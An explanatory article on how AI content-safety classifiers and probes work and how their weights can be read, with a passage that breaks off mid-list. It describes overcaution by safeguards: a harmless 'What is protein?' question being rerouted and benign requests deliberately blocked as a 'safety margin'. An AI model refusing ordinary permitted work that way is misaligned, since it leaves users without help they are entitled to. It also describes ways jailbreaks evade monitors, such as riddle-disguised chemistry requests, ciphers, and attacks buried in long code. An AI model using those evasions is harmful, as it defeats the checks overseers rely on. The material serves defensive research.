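# What content-safety classifiers have learned: reading their weights and internal features

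## What is a content-safety classifier, and which of its parts can be read?

A content-safety classifier is a trained model that labels a prompt to an AI system, or the system's answer, as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots place one or more of them alongside the large language model, the neural network that writes the answers. Training the language model to refuse harmful requests has not been enough, because users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around the refusal. When a classifier labels a request harmful, some systems block it, and some pass it to a stricter classifier or a less capable model. On Claude.ai, a self-harm classifier brings up a banner that points to helplines, according to Anthropic's account of protecting users' well-being.

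A trained content-safety classifier consists of numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the output matched the labels on many examples. No engineer wrote a rule into it defining harm. Whether a researcher can work out from the numbers what the classifier responds to depends a good deal on its design and on who has the files that contain them.

### What goes in, and where the labels come from

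A prompt classifier takes only the user's request, so it can stop an exchange before the language model has written anything. An answer classifier takes the text the model writes. Some attacks get past both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives the example of a user who asks in riddles for "winter's breath", made from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The answer describes gathering fire in a glass vessel and looks harmless by itself, but when read with the clues in the prompt, it is a recipe for hydrochloric acid.

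Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and answer together while the model is still writing the answer. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against separate prompt and answer classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is about half the rate, but with only two jailbreaks in the second group, chance could explain much of the difference.

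Training any of these classifiers takes thousands of labelled texts, and people don't write all of the labels. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) assembled 58,928 prompts, with matching answers, for a classifier that covers finance, medicine and law. For the specialised part, GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts around technical terms, and the harmless prompts came from Wikipedia documents turned into instructions. Three other language models then sorted each text into one of 13 harm categories or "unharmful". A text stayed in the set only if at least two models picked the same category. Human experts annotated the 2,275 examples in the test set.

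Training rewards a classifier for using any difference that separates the two sets of text, whether or not that difference is harmfulness. If GPT-4o's harmful prompts differ in tone from instructions drawn from Wikipedia, the classifier can tell them apart by tone. A shortcut is a cue like this, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not make content harmful or harmless. Choi and colleagues varied the length of the harmful prompts and used more than 100 instruction templates, which probably helps but can't rule out shortcuts.

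### From text to score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation. This list typically has thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person could name.

The simplest classifier turns an activation into a score like this:

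score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is the bias, another learned number. The dot means multiplying each entry of h by its weight and adding up the products. For example, if h has only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.8, 0.3, −1) and the bias is −0.4, then the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4. A sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, here 0.60. The verdict is "harmful" if the threshold is 0.5 but "harmless" if it is 0.9, even though the text and weights are the same.

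Operators set the threshold according to which mistakes they most want to avoid. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied classifiers that detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, counting a given rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as the same rate of missed attacks. Working out a classifier's verdicts therefore requires knowing its threshold as well as its weights.

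### One answer, three designs

Choi and colleagues give a good test case, in which a user asks an assistant to "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". Suppose the assistant complies. The exchange would contain almost no alarming words, but a haircut in finance is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding one can misrepresent what the asset is worth.

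**A small encoder with a classification layer.** An encoder takes in a whole text at once and produces activations but no new text. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 0.3 billion learned numbers that classifies both prompts and answers. Its input starts with the names of the possible labels, each preceded by a marker token, and the haircut exchange follows. The activation at each marker combines information about that label and the exchange. A small classification head multiplies this activation by one set of weights, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies the result by a second set to get the label's score. The classifier picks "safe" or "unsafe", whichever scores higher, which is equivalent to applying a sigmoid to the difference between the two scores and using a threshold of 0.5.

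The linear formula describes only the last stage of that head, because the step that sets negative numbers to zero comes before it. GLiGuard also scores 14 harm categories, and in the set-up that Zaratiana and colleagues used for their results, predicting any of these categories makes the verdict "unsafe" regardless of the safety score.

**A guard model that writes its verdict.** A guard model is a whole language model, fine-tuned (trained further) to give a verdict. The best-known open ones are Llama Guard, from Meta, and Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team. The model receives the haircut exchange with an instruction to judge it, then generates the next token as a chatbot would, except that the token is "safe" or "unsafe". To choose that token, the model multiplies its last-layer activation by a separate weight vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score. Only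 the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" matter here, so the difference between their two vectors serves as w. But fine-tuning can adjust weights in every layer, and whatever the guard has learned about haircuts is probably in layers well before this final multiplication.

A **linear probe** is a linear classifier trained on another model's activations, in this case the chatbot's. It reuses the activations that the chatbot already computes while writing its list of accounting tricks. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' version, the activations from all layers form one long vector h, and the probe computes w·h + b at every token. A running average of this score over recent tokens smooths out isolated spikes. If the average passes the threshold, the system can intervene before the chatbot finishes the list.

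Such a probe is trained on labels that cover a whole exchange, but the first sentences of a harmful exchange are often innocent. Anthropic's researchers therefore weighted the penalty for errors towards tokens where the probe already gives a high score. This weighting heavily penalizes confident false alarms but adds almost no penalty for a low score on an innocent opening.

Probes are attractive because they need little computation. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, the same researchers estimate that a probe that reads every layer takes 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Based on their figures of 46 layers with 4,096 entries each, the probe would have about 188,000 weights.

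| Design | Last step before the verdict | Where the other learned numbers sit | Who can inspect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder | A two-layer head on each label's activation | In the encoder | Anyone, where the developer publishes the weights, as with GLiGuard |
| Guard model | The weight vectors for "safe" and "unsafe" | In all layers of a model with up to tens of billions of weights | Anyone, for Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard or ExpGuard; only the operator, for closed guards |
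| Linear probe | One weight per activation entry, and a bias | In the chatbot, which the probe leaves unchanged | Anyone, for probes on open models; only the laboratory, for probes on Claude or Gemini |

### Access, features and sparse autoencoders

Closed moderation services, such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, give outsiders results but not weights. A probe on a commercial chatbot is even harder to study, because its weights can't be interpreted without the chatbot's activations. So most of what independent researchers know about classifier internals comes from open guard models and small probes on open models. It is a reasonable guess that the big production systems work the same way.

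Access to the 188,000 weights explains little by itself, because nothing labels what each weight does. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space (a fixed mixture of the activation's entries) that responds to a recognisable property of the text, such as being about money or giving instructions. One way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The SAE is trained without harm labels to rebuild the activation accurately from as few features as possible. Afterwards, a person or another model looks at the texts that activate a feature and proposes a name, which is an interpretation and can be wrong.

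Other researchers name the entries directly. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on prompts and answers at each layer of open models, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. They called the entries that kept the largest weights "safety neurons". A classifier that combines these entries across layers averaged an F1 score of 86.7 on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 83.4 for the Qwen3Guard of the same size. F1 balances missed harm against false alarms. This is good evidence that the entries are useful for detection, but a large weight shows only that the probe relies on an entry, so calling it a "safety neuron" overstates the finding.

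### Cheap monitors, and what companies now run

The production probes of 2026 follow on from a study of prompt classifiers, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). In it, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues asked how much of a dedicated classifier's performance Anthropic could get by re-using what the chatbot had already computed. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to get information on bioweapons, many of them disguised by ciphers, other languages or jailbreak templates. The models came from the Claude 3 Sonnet family.

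A prompt has many tokens and the formula needs a single score, so they compared ways of getting there:

- The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt. It did worse than the smallest stand-alone classifier, which cost 0.6% as much to run as the main model.
- The moving-average probe uses weights trained in the same way, but scores every token, keeps a running average and takes the peak. It landed between stand-alone classifiers costing 2% and 9%, for an illustrative cost of 0.1%.
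- The suffix probe appends a question about whether the text is harmful and scores the final token. It performed about as well as the moving average, at a cost of 3%.

Retraining only the last layer of the main model added about 4% to compute and came close to the performance of a classifier that added 25%, though Anthropic kept the true figures confidential. The gap between the mean and the moving average comes entirely from how the classifier combines its scores over a text, which matters to anyone trying to understand a classifier from its weights. In a long document, a short dangerous passage barely changes the mean score.

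Unlike these classifiers, the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe has faced attackers who were trying to beat it. A probe scores every exchange, prompt and answer together, and sends suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Red-teamers spent some 1,700 hours on the system and found one serious jailbreak. In a month-long shadow deployment (a trial run alongside the live service) on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of the earlier exchange classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, from June 2026, reports that Anthropic rolled out its current filtering system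 earlier that year. NeuralTrust, a security vendor and so not a disinterested source, describes the same two stages in the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5.

Kramár and colleagues at Google say that their findings, which concern only prompts, informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. In their experiments, the best arrangement relied on the probe when its score was very high or very low and passed the rest to a language model. It used the language model less than 10% of the time and still missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

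Two newer layers work after the fact. Since June 2026, Claude has also written a short hidden assessment of a conversation after answering, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. The assessment can flag the conversation for review but doesn't block anything. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a tool that looks for patterns across many requests, because an attacker can split an operation into steps that each look harmless.

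### Computation, cause and harm

In June 2026 a journalist at Understanding AI asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the safety filters moved him to a weaker model. The classifier's score had passed a threshold, and a person with the weights could retrace that arithmetic exactly. Finding out what in the text moved the score takes experiments that change the text or the activations and record the resulting score. It could have been the word "protein", the topic of biology, or something less obvious like the shortness of the question. Whether the thing that moved the score makes content harmful is a separate question. In this case it plainly doesn't, but we know that from knowing about proteins, not from reading the weights.

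Sometimes the mismatch between verdict and harm is deliberate. In its description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic says that it blocks many benign requests as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. It also aims to block the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models could not find, and it acknowledges that authorisation separates a legitimate penetration test from a crime. The text of a request may not show whether other models could find the flaw or whether the tester is authorised.

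We can't answer any of these questions from accuracy on a test set. The usual summary figure is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC can overstate performance because it includes thresholds that would block too many ordinary users. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used a version restricted to false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

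Similar results also don't imply similar computations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on the same kind of data as the Haiku-based classifier, and it was almost as good at stopping a fixed set of jailbreaks. But the two ranked the exchanges less similarly than a pair of stand-alone classifiers did, which suggests that the probe picks up on different signals.

A good test result also isn't much evidence of what determines the classifier's verdict. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averaged over the prompt missed 13.7% of short cyberattack requests. When the researchers placed such requests inside long stretches of code, it missed 99.1%. Tests on short prompts alone would have made it look like a decent detector. A shortcut is even harder to notice, because it raises test accuracy when the same cue appears in both the training and test data.

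A classifier's accuracy at detecting harm measures how often it agrees with the labels, which come from a company's policy, a vote among language models, or experts with limited time. If the labellers had misread "haircut" as a hairdressing term, a classifier that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

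## Can a weight be read as a cause?

A linear probe's score is a sum, so anyone with the weights and the activation can split it into parts. Each entry of the activation contributes its weight times its value. In the earlier three-entry example, the contributions are 1.6 (0.8 × 2), −0.3 and −0.5. The first product is the largest, so the simplest reading is that the first entry explains the verdict. The last step of a guard model splits up in the same way.

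The arithmetic is exact, but the size of a contribution depends on the baseline from which each entry is measured. Suppose the first entry averages 1.9 on ordinary harmless prompts. Then almost all of its 1.6 contribution is also present on a typical harmless prompt, and this particular prompt adds only 0.8 × (2 − 1.9) = 0.08. Measuring each entry from its average removes the shared part. Whether an entry with a large product has anything to do with harm still depends on how training sets the weights.

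### Why ranking by weight size misleads

Researchers often rank the entries by weight alone, as Jiao and colleagues did to pick their "safety neurons". This ranking depends on each entry's scale. If two entries are equally useful but the first varies ten times as much as the second, the first will have about a tenth of the weight. Multiplying each weight by its entry's standard deviation removes this effect.

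Weights on correlated entries are harder to interpret. Suppose two entries, x1 and x2, both respond to violent vocabulary, and x2 is always half of x1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 2), (0.5, 1) and even (3, −4) all give the same score on every text, so they fit the data equally well.

The choice among these weights usually depends on a penalty on large weights, which developers add to stop a classifier from fitting chance patterns in its training set. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights. Of all the weights that give this score, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest sum of squares, 0.8 compared with 1 for (1, 0), so the L2 penalty splits the weight between x1 and x2. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights. That sum is 1 for (1, 0) and 1.2 for (0.8, 0.4), so the L1 penalty puts all the weight on x1.

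Under L1, x2 drops off the list even though it carries the same information as x1. Jiao and colleagues' sparse penalty may therefore have excluded entries that respond to harm just as well as the ones they listed. Under L2, if 100 identical entries carry a property, each gets a hundredth of the weight, and all of them may rank below a weaker cue carried by a single entry. These problems are probably worse for a probe that reads every layer of a chatbot, like Anthropic's, because neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. The way the weight is divided among entries can also change when developers retrain on slightly different data.

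Dropping the penalty doesn't help. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained unpenalised linear probes to detect 148 everyday objects from the activations of an image network. They had 100 training images per object and far more activation entries, and every probe separated its training images perfectly. In that situation the training error keeps falling as the weights grow, so the size of the weights mostly reflects when the optimiser stopped. Even the direction of the weight vector depended on the choice of optimiser. The same problem can arise in probes on language models whenever an activation has more entries than the training set has examples.

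### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. A weight vector must both amplify the signal and cancel interference, and a single weight can reflect either task. They call the weight vector a filter and recommend interpreting the pattern instead, which lists how strongly each input rises and falls with the classifier's score.

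Both come out of a short calculation. Measure every variable from its average. Write x for the activation, y for the label and Σ for the covariance matrix of x, a table of how much each entry varies and how much each pair of entries varies together. Least squares, the simplest way to train a linear classifier, picks the weights that minimise the average of (y − w·x)². At the minimum, the remaining error is uncorrelated with every entry:

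Cov(x, y) − Σw = 0, and so w = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, y)

Cov(x, y) holds the covariance of each entry of x with the label y. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ adjusts each weight for the information in all the other entries, so a weight can't be interpreted by itself.

Now let s = w·x be the score. The covariance of x with s is Σw, and dividing by the variance of the score gives the pattern:

a = Σw / Var(s)

Each number in a is a slope, the average change in the corresponding entry of the activation when the score goes up by one. Haufe and colleagues prove that a is the only vector that splits the activation into a part proportional to the score and a remainder uncorrelated with the score.

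With least squares, Σw equals Cov(x, y), so the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each entry with the label. Computing this covariance doesn't require training a classifier. If half of the texts are harmful and y is +1 or −1, the covariance is half the difference between the average activation on harmful texts and the average on harmless ones.

Many researchers who study language models already use this difference of means as a probe. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, identifies the difference of means as the pattern and the least-squares probe as the filter. It applies the same distinction to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The encoder weights, which measure how strongly a feature is present, act as a filter, and the decoder vector, which the SAE adds to rebuild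 the activation, acts as a pattern. Removing the filter direction from an activation is therefore a different experiment from removing the pattern direction.

Developers usually train content-safety probes with logistic regression rather than least squares, often with a penalty, so Σw and Cov(x, y) differ somewhat. The formula for a still works for any linear weights, but it describes how x varies with the classifier's score, not with the labels as Cov(x, y) does.

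### A worked example with chemistry vocabulary

Let y be +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one, with equal numbers of each. Let d be the amount of chemistry vocabulary in the prompt relative to the average. Assume d has a variance of 4 and is unrelated to harm. One entry of the activation, x1 = y + d, responds to both harm and chemistry vocabulary, and another, x2 = d, responds only to the vocabulary.

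The variance of x1 is 1 + 4 = 5, the variance of x2 is 4, and their covariance is 4, because they share d. Only x1 covaries with the label. So:

- Σ = [[5, 4], [4, 4]] and Cov(x, y) = (1, 0)
- Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 1.25]]
- w = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, y) = (1, −1)
- s = x1 − x2 = y, with variance 1
- a = Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0)

The classifier is perfect, and it gives both entries weights of the same size. But x2 alone is useless for detecting harm, with an AUROC of 0.5. The classifier uses it to cancel the chemistry noise in x1. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, and its entry in the pattern is zero.

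Weight-times-value contributions are misleading here too. For a harmful prompt with slightly less chemistry than average, y = 1 and d = −1, so x1 = 0 and x2 = −1. Then x1 contributes zero and x2 contributes +1, so the plain reading attributes the whole "harmful" verdict to x2, which carries no information about harm.

Despite the negative weight, adding chemistry words to a prompt doesn't lower its score, so it wouldn't help an attacker. The added words raise both entries. If d goes up by 2, x1 contributes 2 more and x2 contributes 2 less, which leaves the score unchanged.

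Suppose a developer dislikes having a chemistry entry in a harm classifier and deletes it. The best least-squares weight for x1 alone is 1/5, so the new score is 0.2 × x1. Deleting the entry has made the classifier sensitive to chemistry words, and the same two units of chemistry vocabulary that had no effect before now raise the score by 0.4. If d follows a normal distribution, AUROC falls from 1 to 0.76.

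The size of the unwanted weight isn't informative either. If x2 responded half as strongly to chemistry, so that x2 = d/2, the weights would be (1, −2) and the useless input would have the largest weight in absolute value. A minus sign also doesn't reliably identify a useless input. Haufe and colleagues construct a case where the optimal weights are both positive, in the ratio 1 to 2, but the class averages don't differ on the input with the larger weight.

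They also simulated 100 larger data sets, each with 64 channels and a mix of 10% signal, 60% structured distractor and 30% noise. They then compared the filters' weights with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 for unpenalised weights, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. Patterns computed from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99, and the covariance of each channel with the label did equally well. All the filters had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor, and this recurred across repetitions, so those weights would have passed a significance test.

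The simulated data followed the linear model that the formula assumes, which favors the patterns, but real recordings from scalp electrodes gave a similar result. A single electrical source in the brain accounted almost perfectly for each pattern (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98) but poorly for the filters (0.27 to 0.56).

None of this evidence comes from content-safety classifiers, and the chemistry numbers are invented. But the algebra holds for any least-squares classifier with correlated inputs, and the entries of a language model's activation are certainly correlated. It also applies to a probe whose inputs are SAE features, such as a feature that responds to academic formatting. The developer of a safety probe can check how large the effect is by computing a and comparing it with w.

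### Three senses of "cause"

People who ask whether a weight is a cause may have any of three things in mind.

In one sense, a weight is exactly causal, because it gives the effect on the score of changing a single entry while holding the rest fixed. If x2 has a weight of −1, raising x2 alone by one unit lowers the score by one. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) uses the standard definition, on which one variable causes another if setting the first from outside changes the distribution of the second. By that definition x2 causes the score, and no experiment is needed to show this because it follows from the formula for the score.

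When a probe reads every layer, a weight gives the effect of editing its entry only if the researcher holds the entries in later layers at their old values. Otherwise, an edit in layer 10 also changes those later entries as the chatbot keeps computing, and they have their own weights in the probe.

Another sense of "cause" concerns changes to the text. Users can change words but not activations, and a change of wording usually changes thousands of entries at once. The score then changes by w·Δx, where Δx lists the changes to all the entries. For the chemistry words, Δx was (2, 2) and the score did not change. Finding Δx for a real edit requires running the model on both versions of the text, because it cannot be worked out from w.

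Finally, someone may want to know what makes content harmful. Answering that takes knowledge of the subject, as with the blocked question about protein. Neither an entry's weight nor a word's effect on the score can provide that knowledge.

Weichwald and colleagues show why data on labels and activations rarely let us infer one of these senses from another. They consider experiments in which a stimulus precedes brain activity. If the experimenter assigns the stimulus at random and some brain signal varies with it, the stimulus caused the variation, directly or through other signals. The weights of a classifier trained to recover the stimulus don't support that conclusion. A signal can help the classifier without being an effect of the stimulus, as x2 does in the chemistry example. An effect of the stimulus can also be useless to the classifier. If the stimulus changes one signal, which in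 turn changes a second, the second adds nothing once the classifier has the first.

Content-safety data support causal claims less well than these experiments do, because nobody can assign harmfulness to texts at random. Harmful and harmless texts also differ in topic, tone and author. In Choi and colleagues' specialised training data, for instance, a difference of means would mix harmfulness with whether the text came from GPT-4o or Wikipedia. A researcher can, however, assign a narrower property at random, such as by adding a paragraph of chemistry to a randomly chosen half of a set of prompts. Any systematic difference in activations is then an effect of the added paragraph.

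A probe can also detect a concept fairly well without being trained on any examples of it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe for each object, such as a horse, and collected horse-free images that the probe had wrongly labelled as containing one. They then trained a new probe to separate these false alarms from other horse-free images. On held-out images, the new probes detected the real objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for guessing. The weight vectors of the new and original probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.44 for the sink and toilet probes.

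The researchers conclude that much of the original probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, such as the surroundings an object usually appears in. This may be an overstatement, because they chose the new probes' training images by their scores on the original probes, which built in some resemblance. Still, the new probes reached 74% without a single horse in their training images, which is a strong reason not to name a direction after the label it was trained on.

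### Where patterns fall short

Patterns fix the problem of suppressors, but they have other problems. A researcher who uses patterns instead of weights can wrongly conclude that a classifier uses a feature when that feature is only correlated with the ones it does use.

A pattern depends on the data set as well as on the classifier. If harmful prompts in the chemistry example instead averaged one unit more chemistry vocabulary than harmless ones, the covariance between d and y would be 0.5. The weights (1, −1) would still recover the label perfectly, so training would not change them, but the pattern would change from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). The second entry, 0.5, correctly describes how chemistry vocabulary varies with the score in this data set. It would be wrong to infer from it that the classifier reacts to chemistry, because adding chemistry words to a prompt would still have no effect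 on the score.

A pattern can also be large where the weight is zero. Suppose a third entry is a noisy copy of the label. The first two entries already recover the label exactly, so the third gets a weight of zero, but its covariance with the score is as large as that of x1. The third entry represents harm, but the probe doesn't use it. Fel and colleagues make the same distinction for whole models. A model that screens job applicants may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it.

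The classifier that lost its chemistry entry has weights of (0.2, 0) and a pattern of (5, 4), so the unused chemistry entry varies with the score almost as strongly as x1 does. Here the pattern correctly points to a fault, because this classifier does respond to chemistry words. But nobody could tell this case from the previous two by the pattern alone; that requires editing the text.

Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern, since noise in the score also appears in the pattern. They also note that an input that varies widely can dominate a covariance even if it's only weakly related to the label. Correlations avoid this problem, but they shrink wherever there is a lot of noise. In their simulations the correlation of each channel with the label matched the true pattern less well than the covariance did, at 0.87.

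Covariance also measures only linear relationships. If an entry can be either far above or far below its average when the score is high, the two cases can cancel and give a pattern value of zero.

Comparing an entry's weight with its pattern is more useful than looking at either alone. A large weight with a pattern near zero suggests a suppressor, while the reverse suggests that the entry is redundant or merely correlated. Weichwald and colleagues made this kind of comparison with brain recordings of people told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Some brain rhythms varied with the instruction but didn't help to decode it once the other signals were known, which is evidence that the instruction affected those rhythms only indirectly.

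### Explanation methods that credit suppressors

Few people compute contributions by hand. They use software that gives each input an importance, and much of it has the same weakness. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out with pencil and paper what a range of popular methods give for a two-input classifier with a suppressor. The chemistry example is an extreme case of their set-up, one in which the noise in the two inputs is identical. Applying several of the methods to it gives these values:

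| Method | What it measures | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (the same as the gradient) | Change in score when one entry rises by 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Setting the weight to zero | Rise in mean squared error | 5 | 4 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in mean squared error after shuffling the entry across texts | 10 | 8 |
| Nearest counterfactual | Smallest change that takes the score from 1 to 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
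| Pattern | Average change in the entry when the score rises by 1 | 1 | 0 |

SHAP, probably the best-known method, divides the score among the inputs by averaging each one's effect over every order in which they could be added. In its usual form it treats the inputs as independent, which for a linear classifier reduces it to weight times value. LIME fits a small linear model to the classifier's responses near one input, so for a linear classifier it returns the weights. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a neutral input, also gives the suppressor a non-zero value.

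The methods that give the chemistry input exactly zero all take the correlations in the data into account. They are the pattern, M-plots, which show the average score at each value of an input, and FIRM, which measures how much that average varies. M-plots and FIRM give zero because prompts with a lot of chemistry have the same average score as prompts with a little. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) adds that FIRM and the pattern agree up to a rescaling in this kind of linear problem. It also confirms that making the weights sparse doesn't guarantee a suppressor zero weight, because the best sparse classifier may need it.

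Crediting x2 is a mistake under the definition that Wilming and colleagues adopt, which counts an input as important only if it is statistically related to the label. They call this definition tentative, and it suits someone who wants to learn about harm from the classifier. The permutation result is more useful to someone who wants to know which inputs the classifier depends on, because shuffling x2 ruins the classifier and an importance of zero would hide that. An answer to one of these questions can mislead when it is used for the other. For example, the nearest counterfactual raises the chemistry entry and lowers x1, but adding or deleting chemistry vocabulary can't do that, because the words move both entries the same way.

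The proofs cover a linear classifier with two inputs and Gaussian noise. In real data, a suppressor will usually contain a little information about the label, and Wilming and colleagues concede that its correct importance is then unclear. The results show that these methods can mislead even in this simple case, but not how often they mislead when applied to a guard model.

### Attempts to extend patterns to nonlinear networks

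Small encoders and guard models are nonlinear, so a and w describe only their final step. The main attempt to extend patterns beyond that step is PatternNet, which Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*. They worked with VGG-16, which classifies photographs, and treated each neuron as a linear classifier of its inputs.

For each neuron, they estimated the part of the input that varies with its output and subtracted it. They then measured how well a linear model could still predict the output from what was left. The better the estimate, the worse this prediction should be. In the higher layers, estimates based on the neuron's weights did hardly better than random directions, while estimates based on patterns did much better in all layers. This is decent evidence that the weights in a deep network, at least one for images, mostly serve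 to cancel interference.

The neurons set negative results to zero, so a neuron only has to cancel interference on the inputs for which it is active. Kindermans and colleagues therefore computed separate patterns for the active and inactive cases. PatternNet passes a signal backwards through the network, using the active-case patterns in place of the weights, to show which part of the image the network detected. A companion method, PatternAttribution, multiplies the weights by the patterns to show how much each pixel contributed.

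To test the resulting heat maps, they blanked out square patches of each image in order of supposed importance and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. Confidence fell much faster with the version that used two patterns per neuron than with the others. The plain linear pattern, which is exactly right for a linear classifier, did worse than the weights and better only than a random order. Using the linear formula on a nonlinear network without adapting it can therefore make an explanation worse.

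*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) reports that PatternNet has also done poorly on later image benchmarks with nonlinear suppressors. The paper proposes an alternative, PatternLocal, which explains one input at a time. It fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour around that input, as LIME does, then uses nearby training examples to convert that model's weights into a pattern.

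In one example, the label depends on whether two hidden signals, s1 and s2, have the same sign. The classifier receives x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where d is noise. It does best by computing (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), which equals s1 times s2. Near any given input, the weights of the local linear model are proportional to (s2, s1, s1 − s2). With s1 = 2 and s2 = 0.5, they are proportional to (0.5, 2, 1.5), so x3 gets a larger weight than x1 even though x3 is pure noise. Converting the weights to a pattern reduces the value for x3 to zero.

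The derivation applies the covariances of the whole data set to the neighbourhood of one input, which is reasonable only if the neighbourhood is wide. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the inputs hardly vary together, and the pattern reduces to the weights. But a wide neighbourhood makes the linear approximation worse, so the user has to compromise on the width.

On test images with known answers, PatternLocal clearly beat ten other methods in most of the nonlinear tasks. The exception was a task in which shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise. In that task, simple edge detectors, which ignore the classifier, did as well or better.

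Gjølbye and colleagues state that PatternLocal needs representative training data near each input, and inputs that are aligned with one another, as brain scans are. Prompts are not aligned, because the tenth word of one has no counterpart in the next. The entries of an activation at a fixed layer are aligned, so PatternLocal might work on activations, but the published tests are all on images.

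## What do sparse features reveal that raw weights hide?

A pattern corrects for interference between inputs, but like the weights, it is a list of numbers, one for each entry of an activation. A single entry usually responds to many unrelated properties of a text, so nobody can look up what it stands for. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, explains this with the superposition hypothesis, the idea that models often need to represent more features than they have entries. A model would then have to store each feature as a direction across many entries, and the directions would overlap.

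Suppose an activation has two entries and the model represents three features in them. A mention of disease adds (1, 0) to the activation, a request for instructions adds (0, 1), and academic formatting adds (−0.6, 0.8). If a probe has the weights (2, 1), one unit of academic formatting changes its score by 2 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8 = −0.4, so the formatting counts as a sign of harmlessness. Both weights are positive, so they don't suggest this on their own.

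The same multiplication works for any linear probe, given the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies estimates of them by rewriting an activation h as

h = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r

Here z₁ is the strength of the first feature, d₁ is its decoder vector, c is a constant vector, and r is the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Multiplying everything by the probe's weights gives

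w·h + b = z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·r + (w·c + b)

Each w·d is the probe's weight on a whole feature, which a person may be able to name. The residual's contribution, w·r, has no name, so if it is large, a list of named features explains the score poorly. In a guard model, the score can be split this way only with features at the last layer.

More often, researchers train a new linear classifier on the feature strengths, so each weight belongs to a feature from the start. The signs of these weights are also easier to interpret. An entry of a raw activation can be positive or negative, but a feature's strength is zero on most tokens and positive on the few where it fires. A feature with a negative weight therefore lowers the score whenever it fires.

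### From a prompt to a ranked list

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the prompt through the language model and pass each token's activation at one layer through the SAE's encoder. The encoder multiplies the activation by a weight matrix and sets negative results to zero. Some SAEs keep only the k largest results, which fixes how many features fire on each token.
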